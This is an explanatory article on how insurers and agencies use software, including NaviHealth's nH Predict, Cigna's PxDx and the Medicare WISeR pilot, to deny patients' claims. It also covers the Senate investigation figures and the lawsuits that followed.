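# Automated Denial of Claims: Algorithms and AI Used Against Patients, Benefit Claimants and Tenants

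## What does it mean to contest a claim by machine?

Automated denial of claims is the use of software by insurers, government agencies and landlords to refuse, cut or take back money, care or housing that someone says they are entitled to. The practice is older than the current wave of AI, and much of it runs on very simple programs. A dispute over a nursing-home stay in Wisconsin illustrates most of its features.

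In 2019 Frances Walter, aged 85, was recovering from a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care, and NaviHealth's software estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day the insurer stopped paying. According to her medical notes from that June, she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. She fought the denial, and more than a year later a federal judge found the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and held that it owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. Meanwhile she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes, to continue her care. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported the case in 2023. NaviHealth told them that it uses the tool only to inform families and caregivers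 about the help a patient may need, not to decide coverage. Yet two days before the denial, one of its medical directors had cited the 16.6-day figure in arguing that Walter no longer met the coverage rules.

### Claims, denials and proof

A claim here is a request for money, care or housing that a person says they are entitled to or qualify for. A hospital bill sent to an insurer is a claim, and so is an application for unemployment pay or an apartment. A denial is a decision that refuses, cuts, ends or takes back all or part of what the person claimed. An insurer that approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions has therefore denied part of the claim. KFF, a US health policy research organization, includes such partial denials in its tallies in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

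An appeal is a formal request to reconsider a denial. Under Medicare, the US government's insurance program for older and disabled people, appeals can run through five stages, and the first goes to the insurer that issued the denial. People often confuse three rates. The appeal rate is the share of denials that are challenged. The overturn rate is the share of challenged denials that are later reversed, fully or partly. The wrongful denial rate is the share of all denials, challenged or not, that were wrong under the rules. An insurer can calculate the first two from its own files, but measuring the third requires reopening a sample of denials, including unchallenged ones, and checking each against the rules. A reversal does not prove that the first decision was careless, since the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied.

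Two appeals against the insurer UnitedHealthcare show how unpredictably the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence that settles a dispute, can fall. Dolores Millam broke a leg in 2020, and the insurer stopped paying for her nursing home shortly after the 15 days that an algorithm had predicted. The official record of her appeal held no argument from UnitedHealthcare, and the judge ordered payment in full, finding that the insurer had given no good reason for the denial. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a case with the opposite outcome. A patient named Sullivan had lost two appeals, and although UnitedHealthcare declined to send anyone to her hearing, the judge sided with the company. The medical facts may explain the difference, but a patient cannot count on winning because the insurer does not attend the hearing. Bills can also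 build up during an appeal. Millam's family kept her in the nursing home, and the bill had reached almost $40,000 before the judge heard her case.

An automated tool is any software that makes, recommends or shapes a denial, from a fixed rule to a language model (a program that learns to read and write from large amounts of text). The definition includes "shapes" to cover cases like Walter's. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, interviewed states, insurers and software vendors for *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026). All those that use software to decide requests said that it approves them or passes them to a clinician, and never refuses care on medical grounds. One state said that its system does automatically refuse requests for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form, and tells the provider to resubmit. By the insurers' own account, then,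 a definition limited to denials that no person signed would cover little in health insurance.

Much of the argument is therefore about human review, the requirement that a person examine or sign a decision that software proposed. The weak point of such review is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), the health law scholar Michelle Mello and her co-authors raise a subtler worry, that a reviewer who reads an AI-written summary of a patient's file may already have an answer in mind before opening the file.

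### Four kinds of tool

The simplest tools apply fixed rules. Programmers write a chain of if-then statements, such as "if a patient has a certain diagnosis, approve a certain scan," and the computer follows it. Officials often call such a chain an algorithm, though newspapers tend to use the word for tools that are harder to understand. Fixed rules were the most common form of automation among the states and insurers that MACPAC interviewed. They fail when the rule is wrong or when a programmer makes a mistake in coding a sound rule.

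A data match compares records from different databases and treats a mismatch as a sign of error or fraud. For example, a benefits agency might compare the income a claimant reported with the tax office's figure and demand repayment of the difference. But the two records may cover different periods, or even different people with similar names.

Statistical predictions estimate what will happen to a person from what happened to others. NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, looks for similar people in a database of 6 million, and estimates the length of stay. A landlord's screening service may similarly give an applicant a risk score, a number that ranks people by their predicted likelihood of fraud, error or default. Such a tool can be right on average and badly wrong about an individual. If 16.6 days was typical for patients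 like Walter, some of those patients needed longer, and there is no way to tell from the estimate whether she was one of them.

Generative AI, the newest kind, produces text. State Medicaid agencies told MACPAC that they use it to turn faxed requests into searchable documents and to summarize reviewers' notes when answering appeals. Vendors also sell insurers software that judges whether a patient meets the requirements and drafts the recommendation and the letter. The characteristic fault of generative AI is the hallucination, a fluent statement that nothing in the file supports. Mello and colleagues doubt that claims staff, who work under time pressure and often lack clinical training, will reliably catch hallucinations.

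Real systems combine these methods. A language model may extract a diagnosis from a doctor's notes, a fixed rule may check it, and a score may determine which files a human sees first. In a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, 84% of large health insurers in 16 states reported using AI for some purpose, 37% for approving treatment in advance and 44% for deciding claims.

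### Before, during, after, and years later

The effect of a denial depends on when it comes. The earliest denials come at prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before treatment if it is to pay. A doctor's office sends in the patient's details and the reasons for the treatment, and the insurer approves all or part of the request, asks for more documents, or refuses. It may refuse on administrative grounds, because the form is incomplete or the doctor is outside its network. It may also refuse because it finds that the treatment is not medically necessary, meaning that it is not appropriate for this patient under the plan's rules. A patient refused at this stage usually has to pay the full price or go without the treatment.

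Insurers also review care while it is under way, as they did with Walter. The patient must then choose between leaving and running up a bill that might not be reimbursed. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) distinguishes both kinds of review from review after treatment, when the dispute is over who owes the money. Insurers have used AI for years in reviews after treatment. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026), they are now applying it to decisions about which patients to flag, which treatments to approve in advance and what care to recommend.

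The latest point at which a claim can be contested is long after it has been paid, when an agency reviews old payments, concludes that it paid too much, and sends a bill. By then the person has spent the money, may have thrown away the payslips needed to dispute the bill, and may not remember the weeks in question.

### What a fixed payment rewards

Much of the American evidence comes from Medicare, which has two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, typically for each service separately. *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on the program, explains that this gives doctors and hospitals a reason to supply more services and more expensive ones. In Medicare Advantage, a private insurer receives a fixed monthly payment for each member and must provide the Medicare benefits out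 of it. *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026) reports that some 35 million people, 55% of those eligible, have chosen this version.

Medicare Advantage members get a yearly limit on their own costs, lower premiums, and often dental or vision cover. In return, they accept a restricted list of doctors and a great deal of prior authorization. KFF counted about 170 prior authorization requests per hundred members in 2024, compared with roughly 2 per hundred people in traditional Medicare, where only a few services need approval.

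The payment averages $16,242 per member in 2026, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). It varies with a member's age and recorded illnesses but does not rise when the member needs another week in a nursing home, so the insurer saves money on each week it declines to cover. MedPAC regards this as partly intended, since a fixed sum rewards an insurer for preventing illness and cutting useless services. Federal inspectors, in HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, point to the possibility that insurers deny care people need in order to raise profits, but add that insurers approve the vast majority of requests. An insurer's accounts don't show whether a refused scan was useless or necessary, so the dispute always comes back to whether individual denials were right.

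### One side does this every day

UnitedHealth Group has 9.3 million Medicare Advantage members, and Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024. A member may use the appeals system only once, often while sick. Millam's daughter told Ross and Herman that she made about 100 phone calls to find out why payment had stopped and where her mother could go.

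Claimants also have less information than whoever runs the software, who can see every decision it affects, not just one letter. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients for free, said she often finds the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients. An advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in one state's prior authorization program led to denials of care for large numbers of people, each of whom would have had reason to think the problem was in their own paperwork.

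A denial is not wrong just because it is made at scale. A large insurer can afford better doctors and better software than a small one, and an error in a shared program can be corrected for everyone at once. But somebody has to find the error first, and the people it hurts are badly placed to do that.

### The case for automating

Organizations that automate denials have good arguments, starting with volume. People cannot read tens of millions of requests quickly, and slow approvals harm patients too. Medicare Advantage insurers approve more than 90% of prior authorization requests in full, so a program that recognizes obvious approvals could handle most requests and leave clinicians more time for the difficult ones. Vendors report median approval times of 29 seconds in some cases. For doctors, one case study found that generative AI cut the time needed to draft a request letter for orthopedic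 surgery from an hour or two to 10 minutes.

Waste and fraud are real as well. Estimates of wasteful spending in American health care range from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year, which shows how hard it is to measure. Ross and Herman, whose reporting is critical of insurers, note that for decades nursing homes kept patients as long as possible and sometimes billed for care that patients did not need or never received. Tom Scully, who ran the federal Medicare agency under George W. Bush and later founded NaviHealth, defended the idea behind the company as a way to root out that waste. Traditional Medicare saved about $650 million over four years when it began to require prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides. This is good evidence for checking claims before paying them, but little evidence on whether software should do the checking.

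Automation can also make decisions more consistent. Human reviewers get tired and disagree with one another, while a fixed rule treats the same file the same way every time. Generative AI may not. Consistency is worth having only if the rule is right, since a bad rule is applied just as consistently.

Most of these arguments support automating approvals and apply only partly to denials. Mello and her co-authors, who want AI to handle the clear approvals, also warn that it could make refusing or delaying care cheaper and easier. Nobody has properly tested which effect is larger. As of June 2026, MACPAC had found no study comparing rates of denials, or of wrongful denials, with and without automation.

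### Software that learned nothing

Many of the best-known disputes did not involve machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from past data. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which billed hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients, relied on matching data and averaging annual income. The US Department of Labor accused a large administrator of employer health plans of denying claims in bulk without looking at each one, and the case ended with a settlement fund for the patients. KFF notes that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI.

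These cases belong beside the newer ones because the claimants' position is nearly the same. A program applied the same logic to many people, no one looked closely at any individual case, and each person had to prove the mistake alone. A law that covers only AI can miss such cases entirely. The automated prior authorization statutes in California, Illinois and Texas also cover rule-based programs, while those in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI tools.

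The difference between fixed rules and predictive models matters most once someone contests a decision. An expert can read a fixed rule line by line and show a judge where it goes wrong, but can learn little about why a predictive model gave a patient a particular score. The expert first needs access to the rule, though, and advocates for Medicaid patients told MACPAC that insurers and their contractors often cite intellectual property to keep them from examining the tools at all.

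## How have health insurers used algorithms to refuse care?

nH Predict is the insurance algorithm outsiders know best, although NaviHealth has never published a study of how well it works. Former employees gave reporters internal documents, a Senate subcommittee obtained company records, and patients' families went to court. So there is a fairly detailed account of how people used the software, and a much vaguer one of what is inside it.

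Besides its forecasts, NaviHealth offered to manage all of the care that insurers' members received in the first 60 to 90 days after a hospital stay, and to share in any savings. UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought the company in 2020 for $2.5 billion. Ross and Herman reported that by late 2023 NaviHealth served plans covering about half of all Medicare Advantage members. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs NaviHealth, put the average saving at more than 20% per episode of care. The obvious way to save that much is to shorten or avoid nursing-home stays.

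### From a questionnaire to a discharge date

While the patient is still in the hospital, a NaviHealth care coordinator uses nH Predict to assess how well the patient moves and thinks, and what kind of care should come next. When the patient reaches a nursing home, a case manager runs the software again. She types in the main diagnosis and other medical problems, then picks from menus to describe how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether he can read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needs getting to the toilet. Within minutes the software estimates the hours of therapy, the length of stay and a discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

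NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that the database of past patients behind these estimates holds information on other Medicare Advantage members, including where they lived and how socially vulnerable they were, but would not say more about who is in it. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies algorithmic bias, pointed out that people leave nursing homes not only because they have recovered but also because they can't pay or have poor insurance, and the algorithm learns from those departures too. If the database includes patients whom insurers cut off early, each round of cuts would shorten the next round of predictions, but nobody outside the company can check whether it includes them. Some estimates also looked low even as averages. The software allotted 20 days to a woman whose stroke had paralyzed her right side, though severely impaired stroke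 patients stay almost twice as long on average.

Once the software projected a discharge date, case managers worked toward it. In a training document, NaviHealth told them to discuss the date with the patient and the nursing home on the first visit, and again 24 to 48 hours before a payment denial went out, so that no one would be "surprised." Managers audited the log of these conversations. NaviHealth also told its coordinators to time their progress reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day projected.

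A second training document gave case managers replies to use when nursing homes objected. If a nurse said it was unsafe for a patient to leave, the case manager could reply that the projection was based on similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth's spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair, since nursing homes earn more when patients stay longer. But a nurse can't say how her patient differs from the comparison group without knowing who is in it.

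### The 1% target

In 2022 NaviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. In 2023 it narrowed the figure to less than 1%. The company measured this across all of a case manager's patients combined. If the software projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could use about 101 between them. If one patient needed five extra days, the other nine had to use four fewer in total. The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon went back to the hospital, so these stays could offset other patients' longer ones.

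The internal documents show that the target existed, but how hard managers pushed it is in dispute. UnitedHealth said that the 1% figure was one of several measures, that it was based on company-wide data, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care or judged an employee on it alone. Three former case managers said it was enforced much more strictly. One of them, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, said NaviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including this one. The company had also faulted her for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload.

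Case managers could not refuse payment themselves. They assembled the medical records and recommended more days or a denial to a NaviHealth physician reviewer, who made the decision. If the reviewer denied more days, the patient received a notice that payment would end. In 2021 employees in at least two states complained that reviewers were ending payment for patients whom the employees had marked as not ready to leave. Two of those patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor told the employees that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior NaviHealth manager later said the company did not know of these complaints and that it trains reviewers to read every document in a case.

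The main lawsuit over nH Predict is named after Gene Lokken. By his family's account, he was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. He spent about a month in a nursing home before he was fit for physical therapy, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after 19 days of therapy. His therapists' notes described his muscles as paralyzed and weak. The family appealed and lost, then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023. These are allegations, and UnitedHealth denies that the software decided anyone's coverage. No court has ruled on what part, if any, the software played in Lokken's case.

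An insurer could deny care again soon after a patient won an appeal. Gloria Bent testified under oath to the Senate subcommittee about her husband Gary, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery. She told Ross and Herman that NaviHealth gave her a discharge date before the nursing home's staff had evaluated him, although the company says its policy is to run the algorithm after that evaluation. She overturned two denials in July 2022. A third came a few days after her second win, and she lost that appeal. Gary went home with a fever, could not recognize her the next morning, and spent three weeks in the hospital with bacterial meningitis. He died the following March. Her testimony does not establish that a longer stay would have prevented the infection.

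UnitedHealth's answer has stayed much the same since 2023: the tool is only a guide, and medical directors decide coverage using Medicare's criteria. That can be true without resolving the complaint, because the prediction determines when a file reaches the doctor who signs the denial, and the case manager who writes the recommendation has a target to meet. Several of the former employees objected to Optum treating the estimate as a deadline, not to the software itself. They found it helpful for understanding a patient's condition, and one liked that it got people home sooner, where most want to be and are less likely to catch an infection.

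### What the denial rates show

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has the best figures on how many patients insurers turned away. The subcommittee's majority staff, under the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, collected more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which sells its plans under the Aetna name. Together the three insure nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The staff asked for data that insurers did not have to give regulators, showing how often the companies refused prior authorization for each kind of post-acute care, meaning care in a facility after a hospital stay. Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy, inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat people who remain critically ill for a long time.

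| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, all three kinds | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
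| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Humana, long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS, long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for post-acute care, combined with the growth in requests, imply that its denials rose from about 22,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. Over the same years, its denial rate for all prior authorization requests rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Insurers reported only that overall rate to the government, so regulators would not have seen the increase in post-acute denials from this. KFF notes in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* that later reports by federal inspectors are consistent with the subcommittee's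 finding that insurers refuse this kind of care much more often than other kinds.

The timing suggests that NaviHealth's software may have caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare began moving post-acute care to NaviHealth in 2021, and rates were highest in 2022, the first full year. A company presentation from January 2022 also described a coordinator running nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided admissions.

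Other numbers in the same table weaken the case that the software caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing had already tripled in 2020, before the handover. Humana, a NaviHealth customer since 2017, refused skilled nursing slightly less often in 2022 than in 2019. CVS, whose rates the subcommittee called relatively stable, refused it more often than UnitedHealthcare in all four years. The table also covers requests to enter a facility, while the best-documented use of nH Predict is to decide when a stay should end. The table therefore misses most of the practice that the families are suing over. The subcommittee's numbers show that UnitedHealthcare became much more likely to refuse post-acute care, but they don't establish that nH Predict was the reason.

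Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that denial rates at all three insurers jumped significantly after the insurers increased their use of AI. But the subcommittee found no such jump at CVS overall, and it found no evidence either way on whether predictive software caused the denials at Humana.

UnitedHealthcare also tested the "HCE Auto Authorization Model," which sorted requests into those the computer could approve and those that needed a person. In April 2021 a company committee heard that testing had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate," meaning a higher rate of denials. According to the minutes, the rate rose because the new process found evidence against requests that the first review had missed. That may be correct, since a program searching a long file will sometimes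 catch what a nurse overlooks, but reviewers may also have deferred too readily to the program, a tendency known as automation bias. A fair test would have had independent doctors re-examine the additional denials, but the minutes cite only the company's own validation. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month.

### Programs that can only approve

Like the insurers that MACPAC interviewed, all three told the subcommittee that their software never refuses a request on medical grounds. CVS's records show how a program that cannot deny requests itself can still affect which patients are refused care.

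In 2019 CVS analysts built a model to predict whether the company would approve an inpatient stay. They trained it on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on later ones. The model would approve any request that scored above a cutoff and leave the rest for staff. The analysts tried two cutoffs, one to "maximize auto-approvals" and one to "maximize savings." They counted a "mistake" whenever the model approved a request that CVS staff thought the company should have denied. For Medicare Advantage members, the savings setting made mistakes on 1.5% of requests and produced a net gain of about $3.6 million. The approvals setting made mistakes on 2.1% and produced a net loss of more than $400,000. Neither dollar figure accounts for requests that reviewers wrongly denied.

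Post-acute care did worst by this measure. Even on the savings setting, 5.2% of its approvals were counted as mistakes, compared with 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested using the model to automatically approve 12.2% of Medicare Advantage admissions overall but only 2% of post-acute ones. CVS did not use a version of the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing. The company told the subcommittee that it had kept trying to approve more cases automatically.

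In October 2022 CVS estimated that automating as many as 174,000 reviews of hospital and facility admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs across all its lines of business. It put the savings from 225,000 denials of such admissions at $2.5 billion. That is about $76 for each automated approval and $11,000 for each denial. Earlier that year the company had set aside a plan to require prior authorization less often because the lost savings were "too large to move forward." In the company's accounts, a mistaken approval counts as a loss and a mistaken denial as a saving, though none of this proves that the denials were wrong.

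To reduce the cost of care, CVS also bought software from Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to monitor patients during their nursing home stays. CVS first projected savings of $10 million to $15 million over three years, and within months raised the figure to $77.3 million. It ended the program in 2023.

The subcommittee's findings on Humana suggest that an insurer can raise its denial rate by training reviewers, without any software. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, though 2020 was an unusually low year and the 2022 rate was only 7% above that of 2019. In late 2021 Humana trained more than a hundred reviewers to handle requests for these hospitals. One presentation called the hospitals a "high cost intervention" and suggested questions to put to the patient's own doctor. Humana said the training was meant to make decisions accurate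 and consistent, and its reviewers had previously disagreed. At a session in June 2020, four of seven reviewers refused a case that the other three approved.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

nH Predict makes a guess about one person's recovery. Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis," makes no guesses. It is a fixed rule that compares two codes on a bill that a doctor has already sent in, one for the test or treatment and one for the patient's condition. Cigna keeps a list of which conditions justify which procedures. If the pair is on the list, the claim goes through. If it isn't, the program flags the claim for denial.

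In a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and the news service The Capitol Forum, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong revealed how Cigna handled the flagged claims. Former employees told them that company doctors signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to do 50. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

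Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures against public coverage policies and is meant to pay doctors faster. It added that nobody goes without care because of the check, since it comes after treatment, and that a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim or appeal.

Some of this is persuasive, since computers are good at finding mismatches between two codes and paying a physician to repeat the comparison by hand would add little. But the patient still gets the bill, and the mismatch may have an explanation other than an unnecessary test. The doctor's office may have typed the wrong code, or the patient may have had a good reason for the test that the list doesn't include. ProPublica described a physician, Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor had ordered a vitamin D test because he had bone pain. Cigna refused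 to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary, and an outside reviewer later overturned the decision. Telling a case like his from a needless test requires reading the file. The doctors' signatures were supposed to mean they had done that, which isn't possible in 1.2 seconds.

### How common is this?

Reporters and investigators happened to uncover these systems, which are weak evidence of what a typical insurer does. The broadest count is still the insurance commissioners' 2024 survey of 93 companies. In it, 84% said they used AI, but the figure relies on the companies' own reports and includes a great deal of office software that is never used to refuse care.

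It matters more to patients whether insurers check that their tools are accurate and treat groups of patients fairly. In Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, Michelle Mello and her co-authors warn that many insurers lack solid processes for monitoring either. Mello said that insurers complain of being vilified but "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims." The researchers also warn that algorithms trained on an insurer's past decisions will perpetuate any flaws in those decisions. CVS's model was trained on such decisions, so it would have reproduced the company's earlier judgments, good and bad, and any departure from them would have counted as an error.

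### In court

Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna over these systems. So far judges have mostly decided which claims may go ahead, and at that stage they assume that what the plaintiffs allege is true. No court has yet found that any of these insurers let an algorithm decide a patient's care.

The estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, both UnitedHealthcare members, sued in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients joined them the following spring. At the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Motions Hearing* (2024), UnitedHealth's lawyer, Nicholas Pappas, argued that the case should be dismissed because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws under which the families were suing, and because the patients had never finished Medicare's appeals process.

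On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, along with several under state statutes, according to Becker's in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith that comes with every contract. Both rest on UnitedHealthcare documents that told members clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judge held that the Medicare Act does not block a lawsuit over whether the insurer kept that promise, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory in *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*.

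The ruling means the families must now prove that UnitedHealthcare broke its contract by replacing the promised physicians with software, regardless of how accurate the software was. The alleged 90% error rate for nH Predict, the complaint's most quoted number, therefore matters less to the remaining case than its prominence in the headlines suggests.

UnitedHealth then proposed that the families first see only records on whether nH Predict, rather than a physician, had decided the named plaintiffs' cases, and see the rest only if they got past that question. The court refused in September 2025. On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over a much larger set of documents, some going back to January 2017. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* lists training and claims policies, analyses of nH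 Predict, projected savings from buying NaviHealth, and the performance reviews and pay of the people who handled post-acute claims. UnitedHealth must also name the medical directors and care coordinators involved in denying coverage to 300 patients. These records should show whether the 1% target affected anyone's pay or job.

The judge denied the families' requests for nH Predict's source code and underlying medical guidelines, Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The ruling is consistent with a lawsuit about who made the decisions, but it also means the case may end without anyone outside the company learning how the tool makes its estimates.

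The order relies partly on the Senate figures. UnitedHealth argued that nothing before July 2019, when it says nH Predict came into use, was relevant. The judge answered that earlier records could show what had changed, and she cited the subcommittee's finding that post-acute denials more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using NaviHealth and the algorithm. But a before-and-after comparison depends heavily on the date, and according to the subcommittee, NaviHealth took over UnitedHealthcare's post-acute care in 2021, two years after the date in the order.

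The court gave UnitedHealth an extra month, until April 29, to produce the records. The company said it had by then reviewed more than 40,000 documents and turned over more than 60,000 pages, according to *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton, 2026). Both sides have since turned to damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families argue that members overpaid because they bought a plan in which clinicians would make the decisions, but nH Predict made them instead. On that theory, the families could measure damages for the whole group without proving that each denial was medically wrong.

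UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defense. The doctrine bars courts from awarding damages over prices that a company has filed with a regulator, and Medicare Advantage insurers submit their prices to the federal Medicare agency every year. The families objected that the company had waited too long to raise this defense, but Judge Elkins allowed it on September 1, 2026. Her *Minute Entry* (2026) also gave the families until October 14 to name their expert witnesses. The court had not yet decided whether the families may represent other members in a class action.

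Humana faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict. JoAnne Barrows sued in Kentucky in December 2023, saying that Humana had stopped paying for her nursing home stay after about two weeks, although her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off a broken leg for six weeks. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that in August 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the state-law claims but let others proceed, including breach of contract and fraud.

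Patients sued over PxDx in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Suzanne Kisting-Leung's doctor had sent her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, and Cigna refused to pay for it. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the lawsuit and let the rest continue. The patients' plans left decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, and Drozd held that Cigna could not reasonably read this as permission for an algorithm to decide. As in Minnesota, part of the case survived because the insurer had promised in writing that a person would decide. An insurer that promised less in its plan documents would be harder to sue on this ground.

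In July 2023, the Labor Department sued UMR, an administrator owned by UnitedHealthcare, accusing it of denying claims in bulk. The department alleged that UMR refused emergency room claims based on diagnosis codes alone. By law, coverage depends on whether a sensible person with the patient's symptoms would have thought it was an emergency, which can't be determined from a code written afterward. Someone who rushes in with chest pain and turns out to have heartburn may have been right to go. The department also alleged that for about three years UMR refused every claim for urine drug tests without considering whether any of them was medically necessary. UMR settled for about $20 million, so the accusations never went to trial.

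## What happened when Medicare hired AI companies to review treatments?

The companies in those lawsuits run private health plans. People in traditional Medicare rarely needed approval before treatment until January 1, 2026. That day the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state a technology company uses AI or similar software to help review requests for a short list of treatments. When the company refuses a request, it earns a share of what Medicare saves. Because the government is the customer, outsiders know far more about this contract than about NaviHealth's, including the exact formula for paying the companies.

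### Thirteen treatments

CMS's *WISeR Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026) lists 13 treatments, including steroid injections into the spine, cement injections for broken vertebrae, fusion of bones in the neck, keyhole surgery on arthritic knees, and several nerve-stimulating implants for problems such as incontinence and sleep apnea. Skin substitutes for chronic wounds are also on the list, but only in states where Medicare already has a written rule for covering them.

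CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), which invited technology companies to apply, explains how CMS chose the treatments to review. CMS wanted treatments that had published coverage rules and cost more than the review itself. It left out emergency care and tried to leave out anything that a patient could not safely wait for.

The agency begins its case for the pilot by arguing that traditional Medicare gives providers an incentive to deliver too much care. It cited an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on treatments of little value. Some of the waste is also dangerous. CMS cited another estimate that treatment by doctors and other providers whom the government later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

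CMS also had results from earlier, smaller prior authorization programs. Medicare spending on a handful of outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, and CMS attributed part of the drop to prior authorization. Evaluators of the ambulance program found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths among patients. These results are good reasons to think that checking in advance can save money without hurting people. But Medicare's regular contractors did the checking in those programs, and their pay did not depend on how much they refused. CMS itself called the evidence on the value of AI for this work "nascent."

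### The path of a request

A doctor can send a request to the vendor directly or through the regional contractor that normally processes Medicare's bills. The vendor's software and staff compare the patient's records with Medicare's coverage rules, which the pilot does not change. Software alone may approve a request, but CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires the vendor to have a clinician review a request and confirm that it fails the rules before refusing it. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A request that goes through the regional contractor can take longer, since the deadline covers only the vendor's part of the work.

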